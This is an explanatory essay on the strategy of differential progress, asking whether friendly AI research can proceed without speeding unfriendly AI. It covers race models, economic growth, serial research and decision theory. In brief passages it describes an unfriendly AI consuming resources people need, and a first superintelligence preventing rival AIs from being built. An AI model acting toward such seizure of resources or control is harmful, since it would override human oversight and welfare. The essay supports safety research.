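# Can friendly AI research be advanced without advancing unfriendly AI?

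## Where the question came from

Friendly AI is an artificial intelligence, usually imagined as far more capable than any human, whose builders have given it goals that are good for humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, brought the term into use in the early 2000s, and the institute's main work became figuring out how to build such a system. Unfriendly AI is a powerful system whose goals are not good for humanity, though it need not be hostile. An AI with enough power and a goal unrelated to human welfare would use up energy and materials that people need to live, because its goal gives it no reason to spare them.

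The worry behind both terms goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be clever enough to improve themselves, and that each improvement would help them find the next, until they had far surpassed human intelligence. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues explained in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the Singularity Institute existed to make a catastrophe from such an explosion less likely. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Around 2011 and 2012, its staff and the people who argued with them online ran into a problem with that aim. Making an AI friendly requires knowing a good deal about how to make an AI, and people who give no thought to friendliness can use the same knowledge. This raised the question of whether anyone could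 speed up friendly AI without also speeding up unfriendly AI.

### The terms

De novo AI is AI that engineers design from scratch, without copying a brain or modelling their design on one. The philosopher David Chalmers called this "non-human-based AI". Friendly AI, as the institute conceived it, was one kind of de novo AI. It would be harder to build than other kinds because its designers would have to get the goals right as well as the intelligence.

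Whole brain emulation means running a detailed copy of a particular human brain on a computer. Researchers would scan the brain, work out how its cells connect and behave, and simulate them. Enthusiasts also call emulations "uploads" or "ems". Emulation would require very sophisticated scanning and computing but no deep theoretical breakthrough, because researchers could copy a brain without understanding how it produces thought. A good enough copy would keep the beliefs, desires and personality of the person scanned. It might also think much faster. One example from the discussions of the time was an emulation that did a week's thinking in five minutes, which is about two thousand times as fast as a human.

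Neuromorphic AI uses the brain's working principles without copying any particular person. It matters here mostly as an unwanted by-product of work on emulation. Researchers would understand many parts of the brain long before they could copy a whole one, and other people could build those parts into machines. Such a mind would not have any particular person's values. People at the institute also suspected that proving anything about its behaviour would be harder than for a mathematically cleaner design.

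Finally, intelligence amplification means making humans more intelligent through genetic, medical or computational methods. It need not involve building a new mind. It appealed because more intelligent people might later handle the problem of friendly AI better.

Nobody knew which of the machine routes would succeed first. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports an informal poll of the audience at a January 2011 conference on machine intelligence, run by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The poll asked how closely machine intelligence would resemble the brain. Of the 32 people who answered, 8 expected something close to an emulation, 12 expected AI inspired by the brain, and 12 expected de novo AI, designed from scratch. An informal poll of one audience is weak evidence about the future, but it shows that people who thought about the subject professionally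 took all three routes seriously. A plan that dealt only with de novo AI would not have covered what 20 of the 32 expected.

Researchers now seldom use the term "friendly AI". They contrast "alignment", the work of getting an AI system to have the goals it should have, with "capabilities", the work of making systems able to do more. This is fairly close to the old contrast between friendly AI and AI in general. People in 2012 worried that ordinary AI research would succeed before anyone had solved the problem of goals, and so produce unfriendly AI, just as people now worry that capabilities will get ahead of alignment. Hardly anybody thought a laboratory would set out to build unfriendly AI.

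"Alignment" and "friendly AI" don't mean quite the same thing. "Alignment" often means only that a system does what its developers or users intend, which is weaker than being good for humanity, since they may intend something bad. In 2012 nobody had written down a design for friendly AI, whereas alignment researchers today mostly work on trained models that they can test. These models are more or less de novo AI, because nobody copied them from a brain, though their artificial neural networks are loosely based on how neurons work.

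### Differential intellectual progress

Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, and his colleague Anna Salamon proposed the strategy of "differential intellectual progress" in a 2012 paper, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. It is usually defined as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress", a wording from Muehlhauser's online book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* that the essayist Brian Tomasik quotes in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*. For AI, this means that work on the scientific, philosophical and technical problems of safety should go faster than work on capability. Muehlhauser and Salamon's idea covers all kinds of knowledge, including philosophy, so they treated the older idea of differential technological development, which concerns the order in which technologies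 arrive, as a special case.

Their recommendation concerns relative speed. It is compatible with a great deal of progress in AI, so long as safety stays ahead.

The argument that safety needs help rests on an asymmetry between the two kinds of AI. Building a friendly AI requires knowing how to build a general AI (one that can do most of what a human mind can do) and having a theory of friendliness, meaning an account of what goals to give it and how to make it keep them. Building an unfriendly AI requires only the first. Suppose the theory of friendliness is twenty years away and general AI is thirty years away, so the theory would be ready ten years before general AI. If a discovery brings general AI forward by fifteen years without speeding up the theory, unfriendly AI becomes possible in fifteen years instead of thirty. Friendly AI also becomes possible sooner, in twenty years instead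 of thirty, because it no longer has to wait for the engineering. But for the five years in between, people could build a general AI without knowing how to make it friendly.

So a result can help friendly AI in absolute terms and still make the outcome worse. General progress in AI therefore raises the risk unless friendliness progresses too, and a researcher who wants to reduce the risk has to look for work that advances the theory without advancing the engineering, though the asymmetry does not show that such work exists.

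Tomasik extends the idea well beyond AI. He would replace Muehlhauser's "risk" with "suffering", and he asks which whole fields one should want to speed up. He guesses that faster technology does harm on balance, with many exceptions, and that the social sciences do good. He imagines people in the Middle Ages racing through technology to the verge of general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would also have improved quickly, but he doubts they would have improved as much as they did over the centuries that actually passed. On this view, one should measure how much wisdom a society has per unit of technology when the dangerous invention comes within reach. This is harder to measure than either quantity alone, and for education, economic growth and the enhancement of human intelligence, Tomasik says he cannot tell whether the effect is good or bad.

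He adds a warning that applies directly to the people around the institute. If those pursuing breakthroughs keep up their pace while everybody else slows down to think, those who slowed down become less likely to win the race, and the world may be worse off than if nobody had paused.

### The 2011 workshop

The Singularity Institute held its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in New York on 15 and 16 October 2011. A two-day workshop followed, and the institute published a short report on it early in 2012. According to the institute, its people had spent thousands of hours discussing strategy with researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute and had published almost none of it, so outsiders had few other sources on its thinking about strategy.

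The workshop was an expert elicitation, in which organisers gather estimates from people who know the subject and draw a group judgement from them. Its question was whether humanity should try to speed up the technologies that lead to whole brain emulation.

The group put the chance of a "win", a good outcome for humanity, at roughly 14% if de novo AI came first, counting friendly and unfriendly projects together. The report acknowledged many shortcomings in how the estimates were elicited, and it was unclear what counted as a win. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had done influential work on decision theory (the study of what makes a choice rational), remarked to Vladimir Nesov, another regular in these discussions, that the two of them seemed much more pessimistic than the average participant. Dai wondered whether the group had counted partial successes, such as an AI that fills the universe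 with matter arranged to feel pleasure. If it had, the chance of what most people would call a good future was even lower. The figure is best read as a sign of how pessimistic the group was about de novo AI, including attempts by people who cared about safety.

Despite those odds, the 2011 group advised against speeding up emulation, even though many people in its circle hoped for it. A participant in a workshop after one of the Singularity Summits recalled that almost everyone there, including Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and all of the institute's staff, wanted uploads to arrive before general AI, and that the only dissenters were people building general AI themselves.

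Part of the difficulty was neuromorphic AI, which the report predicted would arrive before emulation. One reader found this puzzling. He argued that knowing how to simulate a neuron helps an engineer build a brain-like AI only about as much as knowing how to make a transistor helps him build an ordinary one. The reply was that evolution has already shaped neurons for making intelligence, which is not true of transistors, and that the brain is a working example of how to put them together. Some parts of the brain are also simpler than others, so engineers could probably simulate those parts well before the whole brain. The reply seems the better argument, though it doesn't show how long before emulation neuromorphic AI would arrive.

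Timing, which the report described as the most important tiebreaker, settled the advice. Work on emulation would, if anything, bring some kind of machine superintelligence sooner. Other things being equal, an earlier arrival leaves less time to prepare and so lowers the chance of a win. The group's best guess was therefore that humanity should not accelerate emulation. This is consistent with hoping that uploads come first, since a person can prefer that order and still think that accelerating emulation would give up too much preparation time.

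Expecting general AI sooner can strengthen the case for emulation research. If general AI is coming soon anyway, emulation research has less time to lose by hastening superintelligence, and it matters more whether emulation or general AI arrives first. By 2023 many people had come to expect general AI much earlier, and the Foresight Institute (2023), a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, held a workshop on whether a concerted effort could speed up emulation, so that human-like minds with decent values would already exist in software when general AI came. The institute said the strategy depended on three conditions: that general AI was not extremely close, that a large effort really would speed up emulation, and that the hurry brought no new dangers or ethical problems.

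### Three options

Dai noticed that the report's argument about timing also applied to de novo AI. If humanity should not accelerate emulation because that would bring superintelligence sooner, it should not accelerate de novo AI either. Muehlhauser agreed and said that the institute had recommended this in print. But the institute was also encouraging work on decision theory, which is part of the theory of de novo AI. Dai therefore understood its position to be that one should not accelerate a whole field but might still advance selected topics within it. The same would then hold for emulation.

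He drew three possible approaches from the workshop and from the paper by Muehlhauser and Salamon:

- favour whole brain emulation over neuromorphic AI, by choosing the topics within emulation research that contribute least to brain-like machines;
- favour friendly AI over de novo AI in general;
- push for intelligence amplification.

Dai was mildly hopeful about emulation. He knew the field less well, but his naive impression was that it offered more research topics that would not help neuromorphic AI much. This is uncertain, because the useful parts of brain science would become available to everybody early on. Another participant in these debates objected from the opposite side, arguing that to tell a machine that suffering is bad, one has to be able to say what suffering is, which may take a good deal of neurobiology. If so, some brain research that seems to help neuromorphic AI also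 contributes to friendliness.

Intelligence amplification has a similar problem, since smarter people would presumably be better at both the theory of friendliness and building general AI. Muehlhauser later listed arguments on each side.

The option closest to the institute's own work was to favour friendly AI directly, which Dai said "seems really hard". He had mostly stopped working on decision theory because it seemed to him to help unfriendly AI as much as friendly AI. The only safe topics he could see were ethics, including metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true), and metaphilosophy (the study of what philosophy is and how to answer its questions correctly). He did not think money and staff would make much difference to progress in either.

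## How to tell whether a piece of research favours friendly AI

Research that helps friendly and unfriendly AI equally, as Dai complained decision theory does, can still favour one side, depending on how much work each has left and how fast each is progressing.

### A model of the race

If friendly AI needs W_F units of research and researchers complete r_F units a year, it will be ready in W_F/r_F years. If unfriendly AI needs W_U units and researchers complete r_U a year, it will be ready in W_U/r_U years. Friendly AI's lead is then W_U/r_U − W_F/r_F years. If the lead is negative, unfriendly AI arrives first.

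Now suppose that somebody publishes a result worth *a* units to friendly AI and *b* units to unfriendly AI. The result brings friendly AI forward by a/r_F years and unfriendly AI forward by b/r_U years, so the lead changes by

a/r_F − b/r_U years.

The rates matter because a unit of work saves more time for whoever is working slowly.

Dai gave figures for such a race in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), to illustrate an argument rather than as estimates. In his example, unfriendly AI needs 1,000 units and gets 10 a year, so it arrives in 100 years. Friendly AI needs 2,000 units and gets 1 a year, so it would take 2,000 years, which is 1,900 years longer.

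The following illustration uses these figures to judge a single result, which Dai did not do. A result worth one unit to each side would save the friendly side a year and the unfriendly side a tenth of a year, so the friendly side would gain 0.9 years relative to the unfriendly side. By this measure the result is good, and it would still be good if it gave the unfriendly side nine units for every one it gave the friendly side.

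But friendly AI still arrives about 1,899 years after unfriendly AI, instead of 1,900. The only change anyone would live to see is that unfriendly AI arrives in 99.9 years instead of 100.

That tenth of a year matters because Dai did not expect the friendly side to win at its present pace. He saw the hundred years as time in which people could act on the problem or something else could change it. For example, many more people might take up friendly AI, or intelligence amplification might produce researchers who are much better at it. The result leaves about five weeks less for any of this to happen.

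*Slower tech development can be about ordering*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws a similar distinction. Someone might want a technology to arrive after some protective development, or simply to arrive later, so that efforts already under way to reduce the risk can get more done. The 0.9 years concern the order of arrival, and the 0.1 years concern how far away the arrival is. People in the 2012 debate also disagreed about whether to judge work by the immediate risk or the eventual one.

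Extra time also has a drawback, since other things can go wrong while people wait. According to *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015), the funder Open Philanthropy's notes of a conversation with an AI safety researcher, Christiano believed that faster AI progress might leave society less prepared. He also thought that AI might help with other threats to humanity's survival, and he was highly uncertain which effect was larger.

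### When the race is close

The 0.9-year gain also depends on the friendly side being very slow. Suppose one of the hoped-for changes gives friendly AI enough researchers to finish in 100 years, the same time as unfriendly AI. It then gets 20 units a year, so one more unit saves it only 0.05 years, while the same unit still saves the unfriendly side 0.1 years. The result that improved the lead by 0.9 years now worsens it by 0.05 years.

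| Units the result adds | Change in lead at Dai's rates | Change in lead in a level race | Change in the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 friendly, 0 unfriendly | +1.0 years | +0.05 years | none |
| 1 friendly, 1 unfriendly | +0.9 years | −0.05 years | 0.1 years sooner |
| 3 friendly, 1 unfriendly | +2.9 years | +0.05 years | 0.1 years sooner |
| 1 friendly, 9 unfriendly | +0.1 years | −0.85 years | 0.9 years sooner |

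In a level race, both sides would finish at the same time, so each side's rate is proportional to the work it has to do. The result therefore helps only if a/W_F is greater than b/W_U, that is, if it completes a larger share of the friendly problem than of the unfriendly one. On Dai's figures, it has to do more than two units of work on friendly AI for every unit it does on unfriendly AI.

This supports Dai's decision to stop, if he was right that decision theory helps both sides equally. W_F is always larger than W_U because only friendly AI needs a theory of friendliness, so equal help always counts against the friendly side when the race is close. When one side is far ahead, equal help appears to favour the friendly side only on a measure that doesn't affect who wins.

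### Economic growth

Dai himself used the figures to explain why he had assumed that slower economic growth was good for friendly AI. With no growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If the economy grows by 5% a year and both kinds of research grow with it, the 1,000 units are finished in about 35 years.

The friendly side has done 100 units of work by the deadline in either case, because the unfriendly side always works ten times as fast. Growth therefore doesn't reduce the friendly side's research, but it removes 65 years in which something might have changed the race.

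Growth might also make such an event more likely in any given year, but Dai doubted that the increase would be enough to offset the shorter period. Suppose the yearly chance is 1% in the stagnant economy. The chance of at least one such event is then about 63% over 100 years and about 30% over 35 years. Growth would have to raise the yearly chance to almost 3% for the 35-year risk to reach 63%.

Yudkowsky added that any rescue would probably involve the movement of people who cared about such problems, which was growing faster than the economy. Another participant called this the strongest argument against economic growth, but said it depends on how much the movement speeds up when the economy does. He expected faster economic growth to speed up the movement somewhat, but less than one for one, and admitted he did not know how to measure the effect.

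Dai's growth case also shows that a lead measured in years can be misleading. With 5% growth, friendly AI would be ready in a little over 90 years, fewer than 60 years after unfriendly AI instead of 1,900. But on the day unfriendly AI arrived, friendly AI would be no nearer completion than it would be without growth.

### Serial and parallel work

Dai's model assumes that a unit of work is the same no matter who does it or when. Yudkowsky thought this was wrong, and that it made the prospects for friendly AI look better than they are. Some work is parallel, so people can divide it up and do the pieces at the same time. Other work is serial, with each step needing the result of the one before, so extra people do not make it much faster.

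Yudkowsky expected friendly AI to need more mathematics and insight than unfriendly AI would. Its builders would have to work out how an AI can rewrite itself many times without losing its goals, and possibly also how to give it the right goals. Builders of unfriendly AI could more easily cobble together many pieces made by different people, and would probably gain more from raw computing power. A richer world has more researchers and computers, so it would speed up unfriendly AI more than friendly AI. He said he would prefer unfriendly AI to be due in 2055 rather than 2035.

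He anticipated the replies that growth gives altruists more money for friendly AI, produces more geniuses who might work on it, and could bring intelligence amplification sooner. But growth does the same for the rest of AI research, which he claimed makes better use of these benefits. He was asking whether a well-meaning person should take or avoid chances to help the economy grow. He did not propose slowing it down, which he thought would have very small effects and might be risky.

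The same reasoning applies to a single research result. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a numerical example in *A note about differential technological development* (2022), which answers researchers who say that their work advances capabilities but advances alignment more. Suppose that aligning a general AI takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If general AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. A discovery that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of parallel work, because the four problems still take 25 years.

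If Soares is right, judging a result requires knowing whether it saves the kind of work that is delaying the friendly side, as well as knowing *a* and *b*. In his example, the discovery does 90% of the work on alignment, but the friendly side still loses the race.

Dai disagreed with Yudkowsky about which problem would most delay friendly AI. He thought that giving an AI the right values was harder than keeping its values stable, because it was more philosophical, and humanity has plenty of technical talent to recruit later but much less philosophical talent. He also thought stable self-improvement might be unnecessary, since an AI that knew how to transfer values could build a completely new successor, give it those values, and do this only a few times. Dai added that work on transferring values is less useful for building unfriendly AI, so *b* would be smaller as well.

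### Objections to the serial argument

Katja Grace, another participant in the 2013 discussion, argued that growth makes research less parallel. If the population stays about the same, growth means each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would otherwise have done separately, each starting out ignorant. In Dai's example, the friendly side's 100 units take about three successive careers without growth and about one career with it. Growth therefore helps with deep problems if they need one person to work on them for a long time.

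This depends on whether growth speeds up thinking or only the chores around it. Grace mentions robotic cars and better coffee lids, which would free some hours but would not obviously help anyone have an insight sooner. She also counts the replacement of researchers as a loss, but Soares thinks that hard fields often need new researchers. One generation builds technical tools around a slightly wrong view of the problem, and the next has both the tools and the youth to find a better one. If alignment needs three such rounds, fitting them into one career would not work, however productive it was.

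Paul Christiano, then a graduate student in computer science, objected more broadly that Yudkowsky's argument relied on a long list of claims. He would give none of them a probability above one half, and put the chance that all were true below 1%. Yudkowsky replied that one can make almost anything look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. He gave his own odds, but in two places he replaced Christiano's claim with a weaker one.

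| What the argument needs, according to Christiano | Yudkowsky's answer |
|---|---|
| The future depends mostly on whether people get friendly or unfriendly AI | 5 to 1 or 10 to 1 in favour |
| This will happen quite soon, and relevant work is already under way | Not relevant to the argument |
| A theory of stable goals decides the outcome, and its main difficulty is serial depth | 2 to 1 up to 4 to 1 that friendly AI has some insight-heavy problems which parallelise badly compared with cobbling together unfriendly AI |
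| A 1% boost to the economy this year noticeably changes how parallel AI research is | 10 to 1 or better that growth affects AI research at all, whatever the size of the effect |

Yudkowsky's odds multiply to a probability between about 50% and 66%. This is more than fifty times Christiano's figure, but much of the gap arises because Yudkowsky's claims were weaker. He was defending a view about the direction of the effect, whereas Christiano was mostly talking about its size. Christiano estimated that a 1% rise in productivity for one year would make the future only about 0.002% worse, even if the whole story were true. He lowered this to 0.00002% to allow for his doubts about the story, and he thought that the effect of growth on the risk of war alone was several orders of magnitude larger.

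He also argued that growth is beneficial because it speeds up most of what people are trying to do, but speeds up wars and accidents less, and ageing not at all. A faster-growing world would therefore have fewer wars and accidents before it reached any given level of technology, and better-educated people would make the decisions about AI. Yudkowsky answered that those people would make the decisions sooner, after less serial thinking. Their dispute rested on an older disagreement, which they set aside, about whether one AI would improve itself so fast that little else mattered. Christiano thought this unlikely.

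Christiano seems right that the effect of growth is small and easily outweighed by other factors. Yudkowsky agreed with a commenter who pointed out that basic research is a tiny part of the economy. The commenter also said that a cold war between China and the United States would slow growth but still speed up research on military technology. These points are stronger objections to using growth as a stand-in for AI progress than to the claim about research itself, since a result that directly advances AI brings the deadline closer without making wars less likely.

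In discussing that claim, Christiano compared AI to a dam. Nobody thinks that adding people to a dam project makes it less likely that anyone will understand the dam before it is built. The comparison is good if AI developers insist on understanding what they build, but weaker if they can get a working system by trial and error and have commercial reasons to use it immediately.

One commenter on Soares's post asked for a matching model of unaligned AI. If building general AI also has serial parts, a result that saves only parallel work on capabilities does not bring general AI any closer. The commenter guessed that Soares would say very little serial work remained on that side. Another commenter noted that Soares's examples all came from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering goes much faster when a country puts enough people on it, as in wartime. The reply was that alignment was not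 yet an engineering problem, because nobody knew how to do it even in principle. Once somebody had invented the framework, many engineers could help. On this view, Soares's argument holds for now, but it depends on how much of the framework is still missing.

There is little evidence on how much of either kind of work can be done in parallel. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, considers AI research as a whole in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He argues that existing growth models wrongly assume that adding researchers always speeds up progress by a constant proportion. Experiments contain computations that have to wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers would be useful only if they could avoid repeating one another's work and combine what they found. A field can therefore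 use only a limited number of researchers at any moment, though better coordination tools can raise that limit.

This weakens the idea that capability research can make use of unlimited numbers of people or machines, but it does not show that safety research can use as many. If AI systems take over research and the number of researchers rises sharply, the kind of research that can use more of them will gain more. Trammell says the limit on useful researchers has barely been studied, and suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see when extra agents stop helping. Somebody could run the same test on a safety problem and compare the two, but the problems that Yudkowsky and Soares worry about most are hard to test this way because nobody knows how to score an answer.

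### What the model leaves out

In the model, friendly AI is worthless until the last of its 2,000 units is done. A commenter on Soares's post suggested that this may be false, because people might develop imperfect alignment methods good enough for systems about as capable as humans, then use those systems to improve the methods before anybody builds the next generation. The friendly side would then face a series of short races instead of one very long one, and in a short race 0.9 years could be decisive. This works only if AI improves slowly enough between generations. The commenter expected at least a few years between an AI as clever as a dull human and one as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann.

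Unfriendly AI may have thresholds too. Most results bring it forward by very little, but one might be the last missing idea and bring it forward by years. A result also makes less difference if someone else was about to find it. Soares expected this of mainstream discoveries, because another team would often have the same idea within months or a few years. He thought unusual research was less likely to shorten the time to general AI, but would shorten it by more if it did. *b* should therefore be an average over these possibilities, counting only the time until someone else would have found the same result.

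No one knows how much work friendly AI needs, either. In the interview *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Christiano said his view had changed over six years. He used to think an AI would have to understand exactly what humans want over the very long term. He had come to think it might only need to respect people's short-term preferences well enough that they stay informed, remain in control and can correct its course later. If he is right, W_F is much smaller than he once thought.

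Because W_F is uncertain, the 0.9 years have some value after all. If the result is worth one unit to each side, the friendly side has done 100.9 units by the deadline instead of 100, and the extra work is enough to succeed if the true requirement lies between those two numbers. Suppose the requirement is equally likely to be anything from zero to 4,000 units, which averages out at Dai's 2,000. The chance that it falls in the gap is then about 1 in 4,400. If the yearly chance of rescue by some other route is 1%, losing a tenth of a year lowers the chance of rescue by about 1 in 1,000, which is over four times as much. The gain and the loss would be equal if the requirement could be no more than 900 units. So somebody who thinks friendly AI may be fairly easy can reasonably accept results that somebody more pessimistic would reject.

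The largest omission is that the people building friendly AI and the people building unfriendly AI may be the same. A project that hopes to make its system friendly does much of the same engineering as one that has given no thought to friendliness, and nobody can tell which kind of AI it is building until late in the work.

Suppose, then, that 1,000 of friendly AI's 2,000 units are the ordinary engineering of general AI, which everybody shares and which will be ready in 100 years. The other 1,000 units are the theory of friendliness, which will take 1,000 years at one unit a year. A result that adds a unit to the shared engineering now brings the deadline forward by a tenth of a year but does not bring friendly AI any closer, because the theory will still take 1,000 years. The same result improved the lead by 0.9 years when the two sides were separate, but here it worsens the lead by 0.1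 years, although it completes just as much of the work for both.

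## Why decision theory was judged to help both sides

The decision theory that interested Dai and the Singularity Institute concerns agents that are programs. A program's choice is its output, and someone else may have read the code, copied it or run it beforehand. Dai's argument for not researching the subject depends on what such an agent needs to know and whether an unfriendly agent needs to know it too.

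### Newcomb's problem

The standard puzzle is Newcomb's problem. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the $1 million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time.

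Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an act by what the act would cause. Its choice now can't change what is in the boxes. If it thinks the opaque box contains the million with probability p, that box alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and both boxes are worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is $1,000 better whatever p is, so the agent takes both.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges an act by what it would expect to find on learning that it had done it:

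- opaque box alone: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The evidential agent therefore takes one box. It would do so with any predictor that was right more than 50.05% of the time.

If both boxes are transparent, the evidential agent does badly too. The predictor puts the million in only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the million. But an evidential agent that saw the million would take both boxes, because it would learn nothing more about their contents from its own choice. The predictor foresees this, so it nearly always leaves the large box empty.

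Philosophers disagree about whether this is a fault in the agent. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a philosopher's critique of a later theory by Yudkowsky and Soares, defends taking both boxes because that guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. On this view, the predictor rewards people for being irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares think we should judge a pattern of behaviour by how well the agent does by following it.

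Someone writing a program can avoid much of this dispute. If the predictor examines the finished program, the choice of program causes the prediction, so even a programmer who accepts causal decision theory would write a program that takes only one box.

### Choosing a policy

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) puts the reader in the position of such a program. An AI has source code S and a string of data X, which contains its memories and what it senses, and it must return an output Y. Dai treats the world as another program, which runs S in one or more places. Each copy of the AI and any predictor simulating it runs S. The AI should therefore consider what would happen in all these places if S returned Y on receiving X.

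He applies this to a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the AI for $100. On tails, it gives the AI $10,000, but only if it predicts that the AI would have paid on heads. The AI starts with $100, and the coin lands heads. An AI that updates in the usual way, by discarding possibilities that the evidence has ruled out, sees a choice between ending with $0 and ending with $100, so it refuses. Dai's AI compares the two policies over both ways the coin could have landed:

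| Policy | Balance on heads | Balance on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The AI pays, even though it knows the coin landed heads. The figures assume a perfect predictor, but with an imperfect one, paying is still the better policy if it raises the chance of receiving the $10,000 by more than one percentage point. This approach became known as updateless decision theory, because the AI never discards the tails case. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the same approach leads the AI to take one box and usually leave with the million.

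In Dai's first version, the AI chose one output at a time, and this can fail when copies need to do different things. Suppose two copies see the numbers 1 and 2, and win $10 only if one answers A and the other B. To a copy that considers only its own answer, A and B look equally good. Both copies run the same code, so they may break the tie in the same way and lose. The remedy is to choose a whole plan, such as "A on seeing 1, B on seeing 2". McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the rule as a formula. For every possible plan f, which assigns an output to each input, the AI computes

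EU(f) = Σ M(f,E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over possible histories of the world E, M(f,E) is the probability of that history if the AI follows f, and U(E) is how good the AI considers it. The AI finds the plan with the highest total before looking at any input. When the input X arrives, it does whatever that plan prescribes for X.

Yudkowsky called his related theory timeless decision theory. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), he summarized it as choosing as though one controlled the logical output of an abstract computation, rather than a single physical act.

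### Why a designer would want this

People rarely deal with anyone who has read their brain, but software is easy to read and copy, and engineers usually test a program before they release it.

Suppose two copies of an AI can each either take $1 or give the other $3. If they follow causal decision theory, each takes the dollar, because doing so gains it $1 whatever the other does, and each ends up with $1. But both copies run the same code on the same input, so they will make the same choice. If they take this into account, they both give and each gets $3.

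An AI that rewrites itself also has to reason about how its code, and the next generation it builds, will behave. The LessWrong Wiki's *Updateless decision theory*, from the forum that hosted most of this discussion, explains that a causal agent models its own decision as having no causes, which is awkward for such an AI.

Yudkowsky thought that if designers left an AI to repair its own decision theory, the repair would be incomplete. He had argued that a causal or evidential agent able to modify itself would choose to imitate a timeless one on a large class of problems, but in a 2018 exchange he used the ultimatum game to explain why he expected exceptions. In that game, one player proposes how to split $10, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Suppose a rival reliably refuses any offer below $9.99. A causal agent will offer $9.99, because a cent is better than nothing. It will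 also build successors that do the same, because it does not think its choice of successor can affect how the rival plays.

The AI researcher Michael Cohen replied that the first very powerful AI could make sure nobody ever built such a rival. He was more than 99% confident that a superintelligence with good goals and causal decision theory would be good enough. Yudkowsky accepted that a causal agent might be adequate for a first AI with a limited task, but he thought its designers should still understand the better theory so that they would know what to restrict.

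If Cohen is right, neither friendly nor unfriendly AI urgently needs updateless decision theory. Dai later came to think designers would have to rely on some kind of self-repair anyway. He wrote in *On the purposes of decision theory research* (2019) that he was not optimistic that humans could settle decision theory definitively, so a potentially superintelligent AI had to be able to find and fix flaws in its own decision theory.

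### Logical uncertainty

McAllister's formula requires a value for M(f,E), which nobody knew how to calculate in general. To calculate it, the AI has to predict what would happen in a world containing its own code if the AI followed a given plan. It usually cannot run that world to the end to find out.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. For example, mathematics determines the digit of pi that is 10^100 places after the decimal point, but nobody has calculated it. A sensible person would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 1/10. Standard probability theory does not allow this, because it assigns probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what one knows. Under the theory, one digit must therefore have probability 1 and the others 0, even though nobody knows which digit is correct.

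An AI facing the counterfactual mugging has the same difficulty when it reads the predictor's code. The code's output is a mathematical fact, but the AI may have to guess it. The AI's own future output is also a mathematical fact, which it cannot know while it is still deciding what to do. In 2009 Dai gave his AI a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplied probabilities for such facts, and listed how to build one as an open problem. He also asked Yudkowsky why he had not said earlier that timeless decision theory was mainly about logical uncertainty.

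### The Löbian obstacle

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, applies to formal systems strong enough to do arithmetic. If such a system can prove that a given statement is true if the system can prove it, then it can prove the statement itself. So if such a system is consistent, it cannot prove that every statement it can prove is true.

Suppose an AI acts only after proving that the action is safe, and it wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The AI cannot check all the successor's proofs in advance, because the successor will find proofs that the AI has not thought of. It needs a general guarantee that any action the successor can prove safe is safe. But by Löb's theorem, an AI that could prove this for every action could also prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones, so its proofs would be worthless. The AI can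 approve a successor with weaker axioms, which could then approve a still weaker one, but it cannot approve a successor as good at proving things as itself. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

The theorem also causes trouble within a single decision, such as an AI's choice between turning left and turning right. If the AI proved that its program turns left, it would conclude that it could turn right only if its hardware failed. It would expect a hardware failure to be bad, so it would turn left. The AI can work this out about itself, so it can prove "if I can prove that I turn left, I turn left". By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that it turns left, and so it does, even if the shop it wants to reach is on the right.

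### What the results leave out

None of these results depends on what the AI values. In McAllister's formula, U could measure how well people's lives go or how many paper clips exist, and the rest of the formula would be the same. A commenter on Dai's 2009 post similarly divided general AI into preference and reasoning about consequences. He compared an AI with powerful reasoning and the wrong preferences to an engineering program that works from a random building plan and so solves the wrong problem.

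A better decision theory also does not make an AI kinder. Some people have hoped that an AI that understood such theories would leave humanity a few stars for game-theoretic reasons, but Soares thinks they misunderstand the theories.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's own research agenda follows the same division. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, lists decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection (how an AI can trust a successor more intelligent than itself) under "Highly Reliable Agent Designs", and covers "Value Specification" separately.

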